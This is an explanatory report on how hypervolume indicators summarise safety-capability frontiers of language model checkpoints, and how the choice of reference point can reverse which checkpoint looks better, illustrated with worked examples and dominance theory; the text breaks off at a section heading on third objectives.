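# How the choice of reference point affects hypervolume comparisons of safety–capability frontiers across AI model checkpoints

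## What is a safety–capability frontier, and how does the hypervolume turn it into one number?

A safety–capability frontier is the set of an AI model's best trade-offs between avoiding harm and doing useful work. To draw it for a language model, an evaluator runs the same model at several settings, some more cautious than others, and scores each setting on a safety test (such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) and a capability test (such as the share of maths problems that it solves). Each setting is one point on a plot of the two scores. Cautious settings tend to score higher on safety and lower on capability than permissive ones, and the frontier runs between them.

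The hypervolume summarises the frontier as a single number. The evaluator picks a pair of low scores, called the reference point, and measures the area between this point and the frontier. A larger area counts as a better frontier. The measure comes from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with conflicting goals, and alignment researchers now use it on language models. But the evaluator has to choose the reference point, and for some pairs of models that choice determines which one looks better.

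A checkpoint is one saved or released version of a model. A configuration is a checkpoint run at one setting, and it gives one point on the plot.

### Why one checkpoint gives many points

The simplest setting to adjust is a refusal threshold. A deployer adds a filter that scores each prompt for likely harm, and the system refuses any prompt that scores above the threshold. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, describe a variant in which the model responds first. Fixed rules then assign a refusal score or, if no rule applies, a small classifier computes one from the model's internal representation of the prompt. If the score is high but the model answered, the system replaces the answer with a stock refusal, and if the score is low but the model refused, the model tries again. The correct refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the system refuses. The over-refusal rate is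 the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that it refuses, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" A more cautious threshold tends to raise both rates. Chang and colleagues calibrate their thresholds separately for each model, but a deployer could instead vary them and plot the results.

Other settings act while the model generates text and don't change its parameters. In activation steering, the operator adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, multiplied by a strength that can take any value. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) plots refusal of harmful prompts and refusal of benign ones against that strength. Both curves start at 0.5, because of how the researchers balanced the test set, and rise as the strength grows. The gap between them is widest at intermediate strengths, then closes until the model refuses nearly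 everything. A model like that is useless, but it can still be on the frontier if no other setting is as safe.

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small "doctor" model to steer a large frozen "patient" model token by token. The operator can shift the emphasis between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining either model. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) does something similar with a frozen model and a grid of weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

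Guidance of this sort can reduce capability for mundane reasons. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested a specialised maths model that solved 79.0% of problems on its own but only 27.7% when a general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, guided its choice of words. The correct answer appeared in 84.8% of the wrong responses. The guidance had suppressed the signal to stop, so the model kept writing after its solution and the scoring script picked up a later number. A point's place on the plot therefore depends partly on how the evaluator extracts answers.

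Blending models gives another family of settings. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends the parameters of an instruction-tuned model with those of its base model, in proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. For both models tested, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, scores on a toxicity test fell as the base model's share grew, then settled near the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed (Qwen stayed between 60% and 62%). Varying the proportion therefore produces a trade-off on one safety test and almost none on the other. Each blend also has new parameters, so the evaluator has to decide whether the whole family counts as one checkpoint.

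The same question arises with reward weights, which set how much a model's training favours helpfulness over harmlessness. Some models take the weights as an input at run time, so one checkpoint can yield many points. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) queries such a model with a grid of weights and grades the replies with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. In other work the weight is set before training, so each value requires a new run. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at eight values of a safety penalty between 5 and 50, which strictly speaking produces eight checkpoints with one configuration each.

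Safety and helpfulness also changed unevenly as the penalty increased. Small penalties barely improved safety, a penalty of 30 gave the best balance, and from 40 upwards the model lost helpfulness without becoming any safer. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, warn more generally that the relation between reward weights and outcomes may well be non-linear, so evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced points. They recommend looking at the available outcomes before choosing one, partly because an engineer who fixes the weights in advance is making a choice that belongs to somebody else.

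*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) plots a frontier for a router with one adjustable setting, built from GPT-4.1 and a safety rule. Overman and Bayati collected 3,552 prompts, each with two ready-made replies, of which the more helpful was also the more harmful. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for helpfulness alone. If its preferred reply led by more than a threshold, the system chose that reply; otherwise the rule chose the safer one. Overman and Bayati set the threshold to meet six different limits on average harm, from 0.10 to 0.60, and plotted harm against the share of prompts on which the system picked the more helpful reply. The six points run from cautious to permissive and lie above the straight line an operator would get by choosing randomly between GPT-4.1 and the rule with different odds. The task is easy because the system only picks between given replies and never writes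 its own, but the plot fairly illustrates what a frontier looks like. Lower harm is better, so the harm axis has to be flipped before the definitions below apply.

### Dominance, and the points that frame a frontier

We write each configuration as (safety, capability), where higher is better for both scores. One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, (0.80, 0.65) dominates (0.80, 0.55) because its safety is equal and its capability is higher. Neither of (0.98, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.82) dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a preference that can't be derived from the scores.

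A checkpoint's frontier is the set of its configurations that none of its other configurations dominates. If an evaluator treated the eight training runs of Nguyen and colleagues as one family, the runs with the heaviest penalties would not be on the family's frontier.

The two ends of a frontier are its safest configuration and its most capable one. With two objectives, these determine the ideal point and the nadir point. The ideal point combines the best score on each objective, and normally no configuration reaches it. The nadir point combines the worst score on each objective among the non-dominated configurations, so it takes its safety score from the most capable configuration and its capability score from the safest. For a frontier that runs from (0.98, 0.40) to (0.50, 0.82), with safety listed first, the ideal point is (0.98, 0.82) and the nadir point is (0.50, 0.40).

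The measurements determine both of those points, but the evaluator chooses the reference point. It is the pair of low scores from which area is measured, and it may coincide with the nadir point, the origin, or neither.

Many figures in the optimisation literature are the other way up. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) and *Theory of the Hypervolume Indicator* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) both assume that every objective is to be minimised, so their diagrams put good points at the bottom left and the reference point at the top right. Rotating these diagrams by 180 degrees gives the convention for safety and capability. The only other difference is that "worst" means lowest instead of highest.

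### From a frontier to an area

The hypervolume is the area of the union of rectangles drawn from the reference point to each configuration, with sides parallel to the axes. *Good Enough is Better* (2025), a paper on the design of metal alloys, describes the calculation in similar terms and notes that the resulting shape is a staircase. Overlapping area counts only once, so the hypervolume is smaller than the sum of the separate rectangles' areas, and a dominated configuration adds nothing because its rectangle lies entirely inside another. A configuration that scores below the reference point on either objective also adds nothing.

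With two objectives, the easy way to avoid double counting is to cut the staircase into vertical strips. Put safety on the horizontal axis and let the reference point be (a, b). List the frontier from the least safe configuration to the safest, as (s₁, c₁), (s₂, c₂) and so on up to (sₙ, cₙ). Capability then falls along the list, because otherwise some configuration would dominate its neighbour. If every configuration lies above the reference point, the hypervolume is

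HV = (s₁ − a)(c₁ − b) + (s₂ − s₁)(c₂ − b) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)(cₙ − b).

Each term is one strip, whose width is the extra safety that a configuration adds over the one before it on the list and whose height is the capability still available at that level of safety. Auger and colleagues give the same sum in mirrored form, with each strip running from a point to its neighbour towards the reference point.

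With a third objective, such as honesty, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume. "Hypervolume" is the general term for any number of objectives. The definition stays the same, but the computation changes. Two objectives require only sorting and adding, while more objectives make the computation much harder, and Guerreiro and colleagues devote most of their survey to algorithms for it.

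When both scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is the origin, each point in the unit square represents a possible requirement for a minimum safety score and a minimum capability score. The staircase region contains the requirements that at least one tested configuration meets. A hypervolume of 0.65 therefore means that the checkpoint can meet 65% of all such requirements, if they all count equally. Equal weighting is a strong assumption because it gives a requirement of 0.10 safety and 0.80 capability as much weight as one of 0.80 safety and 0.60 capability, which few people responsible for releasing a model would accept.

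### Where the measure came from

Zitzler and Thiele (1998), in *Multiobjective optimization using evolutionary algorithms*, introduced the measure to compare search procedures that evolve a population of candidate solutions. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, call it the "size of the space covered". Their test problem in the 1999 paper was to choose items that maximise the profit in two, three or four knapsacks at once, without exceeding any knapsack's capacity. They maximised every objective, and their rectangles started from the origin. Zero is a natural floor for profits, since an empty knapsack earns nothing, but the natural floor for a refusal rate or an exam score is much less obvious.

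Hypervolume reduces a frontier to one number, which can be reported in a table or plotted on a trend line. Zitzler and Thiele liked that the measure scores each procedure independently of its rivals. Guerreiro and colleagues add that comparing sets of points is unavoidable once an optimiser returns a set, and that a single value can reflect both how close the points come to the best possible frontier and how well they spread along it. Hypervolume is also Pareto compliant, which means that, with a suitable reference point, a checkpoint whose frontier dominates another's always gets the larger hypervolume.

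Alignment researchers have adopted the measure for much the same reasons. *Swiss-Knife* reports the largest hypervolume among the steering methods it compares. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports the hypervolume beside three other figures, including the score under the worst-served preference and the gap between the best- and worst-served ones. Both papers use the measure to rank methods. Using it to follow one developer's successive checkpoints extends that practice. The geometry still applies, because it concerns sets of points regardless of what produced them, but evidence about how well the measure serves this newer purpose is much more limited than the theory.

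Zitzler and Thiele, who invented the hypervolume, cautioned in 1999 that it may favour convex parts of a frontier over concave ones and so overrate certain solutions. They paired it with a second measure, coverage. The coverage of set B by set A is the share of B's points that at least one point in A dominates or equals. Coverage detects dominance directly but does not measure how large the advantage is.

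### Two checkpoints that are hard to rank

Consider an invented pair. An evaluator has tested two successive checkpoints of a model at three settings each:

- Checkpoint 1 scores (0.98, 0.40), (0.80, 0.55) and (0.50, 0.82).
- Checkpoint 2 scores (0.90, 0.50), (0.80, 0.65) and (0.60, 0.76).

Within each checkpoint, no configuration dominates another, so all three are on its frontier. Of the two checkpoints, checkpoint 1 has both the safest configuration and the most capable one. Checkpoint 2 is stronger in the middle of the range. At a safety score of 0.80, its capability score is 0.65, compared with 0.55 for checkpoint 1.

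With the reference point at the origin, the strips come out as follows.

| Checkpoint | Configuration | Width (safety) | Height (capability) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.82) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.410 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.55) | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| 1 | (0.98, 0.40) | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.072 |
| 1 | Hypervolume | | | 0.647 |
| 2 | (0.60, 0.76) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.456 |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.65) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.130 |
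| 2 | (0.90, 0.50) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | Hypervolume | | | 0.636 |

Checkpoint 1's total is higher by 0.011, just under 2%. An evaluator who saw only the two totals would probably conclude that the model got slightly worse between releases.

Neither checkpoint dominates the other, however. Checkpoint 2 has no configuration that matches checkpoint 1's safety of 0.98 or its capability of 0.82. But checkpoint 2 covers (equals or beats on both measures) one of checkpoint 1's three configurations, the one at (0.80, 0.55), while checkpoint 1 covers none of checkpoint 2's three. Coverage therefore favors checkpoint 2, even though the hypervolume favors checkpoint 1. This pair is a hard case because, if one frontier had dominated the other, the hypervolume would only have confirmed what the plot already showed.

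The narrow lead is the difference between two larger areas that nearly cancel. The two staircases share an area of 0.585. Checkpoint 1 alone covers a further 0.062, and checkpoint 2 alone a further 0.051. Checkpoint 2's extra area lies in the middle of the plot, at safety scores between 0.50 and 0.90 and capability scores of at least 0.40. Checkpoint 1's extra area consists of a thin band of high capability that stretches from a safety of 0.50 down to zero, and a narrow column of very high safety that reaches down to zero capability. Much of checkpoint 1's lead thus comes from requirements that hardly anyone would set. Raising the reference point removes those parts and can reverse the order of the two checkpoints.

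## What does a larger hypervolume prove about two checkpoints?

A larger hypervolume for one checkpoint proves that the other does not dominate it, but not that the first is better. In the invented pair, for example, checkpoint 1 has the larger hypervolume when the reference point is the origin, although neither checkpoint dominates the other.

### What dominance guarantees

Dominance between whole checkpoints builds on dominance between configurations. One checkpoint covers another if, for every configuration of the second, the first has one that is at least as good on both scores. It dominates the other if it covers it and the other does not cover it in return. If neither covers the other, the two are incomparable. (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, call the second relation "better" and keep "dominates" for a stricter one.)

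*The Magnitude of Dominated Sets* (Emmerich, 2026) distinguishes weak from strict Pareto compliance. A measure is weakly compliant if a checkpoint that covers another never gets a lower value. It is strictly compliant if a checkpoint that dominates another always gets a higher value. Hypervolume is weakly compliant for any reference point, but whether it is strictly compliant depends on which reference point is chosen.

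If checkpoint B covers checkpoint A, A's dominated region cannot have a larger area than B's. For any point in A's region, some configuration of A is at least as good on both scores, and B has a configuration at least as good as that one. The point therefore also lies in B's region, so A's region fits inside B's.

For the strict half, suppose that B dominates A. Then B has a configuration p that A does not cover, so every configuration of A falls short of p on safety, capability or both. For each configuration of A, take the larger of its two shortfalls, and let g be the smallest of these. Every point inside the square of side g with p at its top right corner beats each configuration of A on at least one score, so the square lies outside A's region. It lies inside B's region because p dominates all of it. If the whole square is above the reference point, B's hypervolume exceeds A's by at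 least g².

Suppose an older checkpoint has a single configuration at (0.80, 0.60) and a newer one has a single configuration at (0.85, 0.65). Here g is 0.05, so the newer checkpoint's hypervolume must be larger by at least 0.0025. With the origin as the reference point, the difference is 0.0725, so the bound is loose, but the proof only needs the bound to be positive.

If the reference point excludes part of the square, a smaller square still works, provided that p scores above the reference point on both objectives. If p equals the reference point on either objective, its rectangle has zero area. Suppose a new checkpoint keeps every old configuration and adds one at (0.99, 0.20) that is safer than any of them. The new checkpoint dominates the old one, but their hypervolumes are equal if the reference point's capability score is 0.20 or more.

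*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) includes this condition in its statement of strict compliance, which covers only sets that lie entirely above the reference point (in the convention used here). The proof needs only one uncovered configuration above the reference point. The condition can fail even when the reference point is the origin. A model that refuses everything may score (1.00, 0.00), and this configuration adds no area. Leaving it out matters little, but with a higher reference point, useful configurations can also add no area.

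### Reading the guarantee backwards

Evaluators normally use hypervolume in the other direction. They have two totals and want to know what these imply about the checkpoints.

If checkpoint B has a larger hypervolume than checkpoint A, B has at least one configuration that no configuration in A matches or beats on both scores. Otherwise A would cover B, B's region would fit inside A's, and B's hypervolume could not be larger. This holds for any reference point because the argument uses only weak compliance. Therefore, either B dominates A or the two are incomparable. Zitzler and colleagues call the permissible conclusion "not worse", and they show why nothing stronger follows by drawing two incomparable sets with different hypervolumes.

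Even a much larger hypervolume does not prove that one checkpoint dominates another. If one checkpoint has a single configuration with safety 0.90 and capability 0.90, and another has a single configuration with safety 0.91 and capability 0.10, their hypervolumes measured from the origin are 0.81 and 0.091. The first is almost nine times as large, but the first checkpoint does not dominate because the second is safer by 0.01. Most people would still choose the first, and probably rightly, but they would be judging that 0.01 of safety is worth less than 0.80 of capability, a judgement that dominance does not require.

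Equal hypervolumes are also ambiguous. The two frontiers can be identical, they can be incomparable but happen to cover equal areas, or one can dominate the other but improve on it only outside the region bounded by the reference point.

An evaluator who has the configurations can check dominance directly, without a reference point. With three configurations per checkpoint, this takes nine comparisons of two scores each. Zitzler and colleagues call this the simplest method of comparison. They say people use numerical measures to find out how much better one set is when it is better, and in what respects it is better when neither dominates. Both answers depend on assumptions about what the decision-maker wants.

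### Could a better single-set measure detect dominance?

Hypervolume is a single-set indicator, meaning it assigns a number to one checkpoint without reference to any other. Zitzler and colleagues proved that, in general, no indicator of this kind, or combination of several, can show whether one checkpoint dominates another, though the conditions of the proof matter a good deal for AI evaluations.

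Their first theorem covers any method that computes a finite list of indicators for each of two sets separately, then applies a fixed yes-or-no rule to the two lists. With two or more objectives that can take any real value, no such method returns yes if and only if the first set dominates the second.

The proof compares two sizes of infinity. On a line that slopes down from left to right across the plot, no point dominates any other, so every subset of the line is a possible frontier. If two different subsets received the same list of numbers, the rule would have to give both the same verdict against any third set. But Zitzler and colleagues show that one of the two always dominates some third set that the other does not, so every subset needs its own list. The line has more subsets than there are finite lists of real numbers, so the method cannot exist.

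This argument needs frontiers with infinitely many points, but an evaluator who tests at most ten settings per checkpoint has at most ten points on each frontier. For sets of limited size, the same paper proves the opposite result, that a single number is enough. The construction interleaves the digits of all the scores. For example, a configuration at (0.80, 0.55) becomes 0.8505, which takes the first digit of each score and then the second digit of each. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover the scores and check dominance. The number works only because it encodes every score, and a larger value does not mean a better checkpoint. Zitzler and colleagues consider the construction theoretically rather than practically useful.

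People reading a score take for granted that one set is at least as good as another exactly when all its indicators are at least as high. The second theorem shows that this condition requires at least as many indicators as objectives, even if every set has only one configuration.

Of any two numbers, one is at least as high as the other, so a single indicator must rank one of the configurations (0.98, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.82) at least as high as the other. The rule then reports a dominance that does not exist, since each configuration is better on one objective. Changing the reference point cannot fix this, and neither can replacing hypervolume with another single-number indicator.

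Measures that take both checkpoints as input do not have these limits. Coverage is one such measure, if the evaluator computes it in both directions. However, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of checkpoints, whereas hypervolume needs only one value per checkpoint.

These theorems are about sets of points, so they apply to language model checkpoints as well as to the output of search algorithms. But they take the points as given. Zitzler and colleagues assume a single run of each algorithm and leave random variation for later work.

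### Is hypervolume the only strictly compliant measure?

Papers that recommend hypervolume often say that no other measure offers the same guarantee. Bader and Zitzler (2008), in *HypE*, called it the only single-set measure known to be strictly monotonic with respect to dominance, and Bringmann and Friedrich (2010), in *The Maximum Hypervolume Set Yields Near-optimal Approximation*, repeated the claim. Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009), in *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, were more careful, saying only that they knew of no measure with this property that was not based on hypervolume.

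Their qualification allows for the weighted hypervolume, which counts some parts of the plot more heavily than others. An evaluator could use it to give less weight to requirements that nobody would set. *Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* (Emmerich, 2026) shows that such a measure remains strictly compliant exactly when the total weight is finite and the weight is positive almost everywhere above the reference point. A region can therefore have very little weight without breaking compliance, but if it has none, an improvement confined to that region won't change the weighted hypervolume.

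The claim is no longer true for two objectives. *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration* (Schäpermeier and Kerschke, 2024) showed that a measure called R2 is also strictly compliant when computed exactly. R2 is based on a hypothetical population of users who weigh the two objectives differently. Each user multiplies a configuration's shortfall from the ideal point on each objective by that objective's weight, takes the larger product as the configuration's score, and picks the configuration with the lowest score. R2 is the average of these lowest scores over all users, so lower is better.

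Researchers usually approximate that average with a finite sample of weights. The measure then misses any improvement that benefits only users whose weights fall between the sampled ones, so it is only weakly compliant. Schäpermeier and Kerschke integrate over every weight, which for two objectives takes little more than sorting the points. They also note that the 1998 paper that introduced R2 described the exact version as compliant but did not explain how to compute it. If so, the claim that only hypervolume has this property was always wrong, and people overlooked the exception because nobody was computing the exact version.

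*Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* shows that hypervolume can be written as an R2-type average with a different rule for scoring configurations. But Emmerich proved that no weighting of the area above the reference point reproduces exact R2 for every set. The counterexample is a configuration that equals the reference point on one objective and is better on the other. It has no area, so its weighted hypervolume is zero under any weighting, but some of the imagined users prefer it to the reference point, so the two have different R2 values.

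In 2026, Emmerich proposed another candidate, "magnitude", a notion of size from metric geometry, and proved that it is strictly compliant even when configurations are level with the reference point. For two objectives, however, magnitude is exactly a quarter of the ordinary hypervolume measured from a reference point two units lower on each objective. It equals 1, plus half the sum of the best score on each objective, plus a quarter of the original hypervolume, with all scores measured from the original reference point. Emmerich's example, the points (1, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 1), has a magnitude of 29/4, and its hypervolume from (−2, −2) is 29. Configurations that were level with the original reference point now count because they are above the lower one.

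So hypervolume has at least one alternative in two dimensions, exact R2. Using it doesn't support a stronger inference, because exact R2 is also a single number and the second theorem applies to it too. Agreement between the two measures doesn't prove dominance either. With (1, 1) as the ideal point and uniformly distributed weights, exact R2 is about 0.148 for checkpoint 1 of the invented pair and 0.154 for checkpoint 2. This ranks them the same way as hypervolume from the origin, even though the two checkpoints are incomparable.

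### Percentage gains have no fixed meaning

When one checkpoint dominates another, hypervolume ranks them correctly, and an evaluator might also report the size of the difference. For example, the earlier move from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.85, 0.65) improves both scores by 0.05.

| Reference point | Hypervolume before | Hypervolume after | Gain in area | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 7.2800 | 7.5525 | 0.2725 | 3.7% |
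| (0, 0) | 0.4800 | 0.5525 | 0.0725 | 15% |
| (0.70, 0.50) | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 125% |
| (0.79, 0.59) | 0.0001 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 3,500% |

The models and their scores are the same in every row. As the reference point approaches the older configuration, the starting area shrinks towards zero and the percentage grows without limit. As the reference point moves far below both configurations, the percentage falls towards zero. The change is continuous, so an evaluator can get any positive percentage by choosing the right reference point. Magnitude implicitly uses the first row when its own reference point is the origin.

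The gain in area can also depend on the reference point, but not when only a configuration in the middle of the frontier improves, because its neighbours enclose the extra area. Suppose that checkpoint 2's middle configuration moved from (0.80, 0.65) to (0.82, 0.67) and the other two did not change. The extra area is 0.0074 from any reference point at or below (0.60, 0.50). This is a 1.2% increase from the origin and a 25% increase from (0.60, 0.50), because the starting area is much smaller when measured from (0.60, 0.50).

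With the origin as the reference point, the 0.0725 gain in area means that the newer checkpoint meets an additional 7.25% of all possible requirements, weighted equally. A percentage gain divides this increase by the share of requirements that the older checkpoint already met, most of which may be trivial. Readers need both the reference point and the older checkpoint's area to convert one figure into the other.

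### What an evaluator may say about each kind of pair

If direct comparison shows that a newer checkpoint dominates an older one, the evaluator can say so without mentioning hypervolume. Whichever configuration of the older checkpoint a deployer prefers, the newer one has a configuration at least as safe and at least as capable on the same tests. It also achieves a combination of scores that the older one can't match. Hypervolume adds a measure of how large the improvement is, but that number is meaningful only alongside its reference point and scales.

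For an incomparable pair, each checkpoint meets some requirement that the other fails. In the invented pair, only checkpoint 1 can offer a safety of 0.95 with a capability of 0.35, and only checkpoint 2 can offer 0.80 with 0.60. A ranking can keep every preference that dominance establishes and add preferences between sets that dominance leaves unranked, which Zitzler, Thiele and Bader call refinement in *On Set-Based Multiobjective Optimization*. They warn that adding preferences arbitrarily can create cycles, in which a chain of preferences leads back to the set it started from. Hypervolume avoids cycles as long as the reference point and scales stay fixed, because it gives each set a single number. But the preferences it adds come from whoever chose the reference point. The evaluator can report that neither checkpoint dominates and that checkpoint 1 has the larger hypervolume from the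 origin, by 0.011. Calling checkpoint 1 better would require a reason to value the area from the origin in particular.

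## How can moving the reference point change which checkpoint looks better?

Moving the reference point can reverse which checkpoint has the larger hypervolume, even when the configurations stay the same. With the origin as the reference point, checkpoint 1 of the invented pair leads by 0.647 to 0.636. Checkpoint 2 leads by 0.096 to 0.045 when the reference point is (0.50, 0.40), the nadir point of the two checkpoints' combined frontier. With two objectives, a short formula predicts how much a move changes the difference in hypervolume, and the only scores it uses are each checkpoint's best safety and best capability.

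### The rule for two objectives

Safety is again on the horizontal axis. If no configuration scores below the reference point on either objective, lowering that point by *a* in safety and *b* in capability adds three pieces to each checkpoint's area.

One piece is a strip on the left, of width a. Every configuration is safe enough for the requirements in this strip, so its height is the checkpoint's best capability minus the old capability reference. Another piece is a strip along the bottom, of height b. By the same argument, its length is the checkpoint's best safety minus the old safety reference. The third piece is a rectangle of area ab in the corner between the strips.

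To compare two checkpoints, subtract one's gain from the other's. The corner rectangle is the same for both, so it cancels, and so does the old reference point. What remains is

change in lead = b × (lead in best safety) + a × (lead in best capability).

A lead here is checkpoint 1's value minus checkpoint 2's, so it can be negative.

The formula multiplies the move on each objective by the lead on the other. This is because lowering the safety reference, for example, adds requirements with very low safety thresholds, and the checkpoint with the most capable configuration meets more of them. An evaluator who sets a lax safety reference therefore rewards capability, perhaps without meaning to.

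The rule holds as long as every configuration scores at or above the reference point, both before and after the move. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), a paper on training language models, includes this condition in its definition of hypervolume. *Which Preferences to Train On?* places its reference point somewhat below the worst score of any method it compares, so the rule also applies to its two-objective results.

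### What follows from the rule

Only the extreme configurations on each frontier affect how the lead changes when the reference point moves. Those in the middle still affect the size of the lead. If the two checkpoints have the same best safety and the same best capability, the lead is the same from every reference point the rule covers. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) relies on this property. Part of its analysis assumes that every set contains both ends of the front, so the reference point no longer matters there.

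An evaluator could make the checkpoints' best safety scores equal by giving both a configuration that refuses everything, at (1.00, 0.00). This only helps when the capability reference is zero or less, because a higher reference excludes the new configuration.

If one checkpoint has both the higher best safety score and the higher best capability score, lowering the reference point on either objective always helps it relative to the other. If each checkpoint leads on one score, lowering the safety reference helps the checkpoint with the higher best capability score, and lowering the capability reference helps the one with the higher best safety score. In that case, some moves that change both references leave the difference in hypervolume unchanged.

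The formula is linear in a and b, so the reference points from which two checkpoints tie form a straight line, unless their extremes are equal. A different checkpoint leads on each side of this break-even line. If the line lies entirely outside the range of reference points that anyone would consider, the choice of reference point affects the size of the lead but not which checkpoint has it.

### The break-even line for the running pair

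With the nadir point as the reference, checkpoint 1's hypervolume is 0.051 lower than checkpoint 2's. However, checkpoint 1's best safety is 0.08 higher (0.98 against 0.90), and its best capability is 0.06 higher (0.82 against 0.76). Moving the reference to the origin lowers it by 0.50 in safety and 0.40 in capability, which shifts the hypervolume difference in checkpoint 1's favor by 0.40 × 0.08 + 0.50 × 0.06 = 0.062. Checkpoint 1 is then ahead by 0.011, which matches the totals.

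Starting from the origin instead, checkpoint 1's lead at any reference point up to the nadir point is

0.011 − 0.06 × (safety reference) − 0.08 × (capability reference),

and the break-even line is 0.06 × safety + 0.08 × capability = 0.011. It crosses the safety axis at about 0.18 and the capability axis at about 0.14.

| Reference point | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
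| (−1, −1) | 3.447 | 3.296 | +0.151 |
| (0, 0) | 0.647 | 0.636 | +0.011 |
| (0.07, 0.07) | 0.5259 | 0.5247 | +0.0012 |
| (0.10, 0.10) | 0.477 | 0.480 | −0.003 |
| (0, 0.25) | 0.402 | 0.411 | −0.009 |
| (0.50, 0.40) | 0.045 | 0.096 | −0.051 |

Raising both coordinates of the reference point from 0.07 to 0.10 is enough to reverse the ranking and put checkpoint 2 ahead. A reference point of (0, 0.25) also puts checkpoint 2 ahead. An evaluator might reasonably choose it because guessing on a test with four options per question scores about 0.25.

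Only about 6% of the reference points between the origin and the nadir point favour checkpoint 1, so the origin is an unusual choice for this pair. This small share doesn't show that checkpoint 2 is better, because these reference points aren't necessarily equally reasonable. Moving the reference point within this range can change the lead by at most 0.062, so if checkpoint 1 had led by 0.07 with the origin as the reference point, it would have led everywhere else in the range too.

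When the nadir point is the reference, checkpoint 1's safest configuration adds no area because it has the same capability as that point, and its most capable configuration adds none because it has the same safety. All of checkpoint 1's hypervolume of 0.045 comes from its middle configuration, (0.80, 0.55), which checkpoint 2 dominates. The comparison therefore leaves out the two configurations in which checkpoint 1 is strongest.

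### Above the nadir point

Once the reference point rises past a configuration, that configuration adds nothing to the hypervolume and the formula no longer holds. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that hypervolumes can be highly sensitive to the reference point, and mentions this cut-off in particular.

Raising the safety reference slightly removes a thin vertical slice from each checkpoint's area. The slice's height is the checkpoint's best capability at that level of safety, minus the capability reference. One checkpoint's lead over the other therefore changes in proportion to the gap between their best capabilities at that level. As long as the reference stays below every configuration's safety score, this gap is the difference in their best overall capability, which gives the linear rule.

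For the running pair, raising the safety reference from zero while keeping the capability reference at zero changes the leader twice. Checkpoint 1 starts with the larger area but loses its lead at about 0.18. Up to a safety of 0.50, its best capability is 0.06 higher than checkpoint 2's, so raising the reference removes more of its area. Above 0.50, checkpoint 1's most capable configuration no longer counts and its best capability drops to 0.55, while checkpoint 2's is still 0.76. Checkpoint 2 then loses area faster, and checkpoint 1 retakes the lead at about 0.59. Checkpoint 2's area reaches zero at 0.90, and checkpoint 1 stays ahead until its own area reaches zero at 0.98.

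So the ranking of the two checkpoints reverses twice as the reference point's safety value increases. An evaluator who requires a safety of at least 0.30 would report that checkpoint 2 is better, and one who requires at least 0.70 would report the opposite. Both reports are reasonable given their requirements, but a reader who sees only the hypervolume totals can't tell which requirement the evaluator used.

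### Two published reversals

*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020), a review of how software engineers compare sets of solutions, gives a small example of a reversal. Lower scores are better in the example, so the reference point lies above and to the right of the points, and moving it outwards corresponds to lowering it in this report. Set A has two extreme points, (0, 5) and (5, 0). Set B has four points between them: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1).

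With the reference point at (6, 6), A's area is 11 and B's is 19, so B looks better. At (11, 11), A's area is 96 and B's is 94, so A looks better. A's best value on each objective is 0 and B's is 1, so A is better by 1 on both. The reference point moves outwards by 5 on both objectives, so the rule predicts that A's area minus B's will rise by 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10, which matches the change from −8 to +2. The rule also predicts a tie at (10, 10), where direct calculation gives 75 for both sets.

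Li and colleagues regard this behaviour as useful and suggest a distant reference point for a decision-maker who prefers extreme solutions. This makes sense if the decision-maker chose the distance for that reason. If the distance comes from a software default or habit, the comparison still favours extreme solutions, even if the decision-maker doesn't.

*Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017), which proposes a measure without a reference point, provides the second example. Lower is again better. With the reference point at (11, 9), set P has an area of 44 and set Q has 40. With it at (10, 11), P has 48 and Q has 49. The reference point moves inwards by 1 on the first objective and outwards by 2 on the second, and P's lead changes by −5, from 4 to −1. According to the rule, twice P's lead in the best first value, minus its lead in the best second value, must equal −5. This would hold if, for example,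 Q were better by 2 on the first and P by 1 on the second. The paper plots the sets without listing their coordinates, so this example only partly checks the rule, whereas the first confirms it in full.

Neither of their two reference points is clearly farther from the data. So the ranking can reverse when the balance between the objectives changes, even if the reference point stays about equally far from the data.

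### Why a third objective makes the choice matter more

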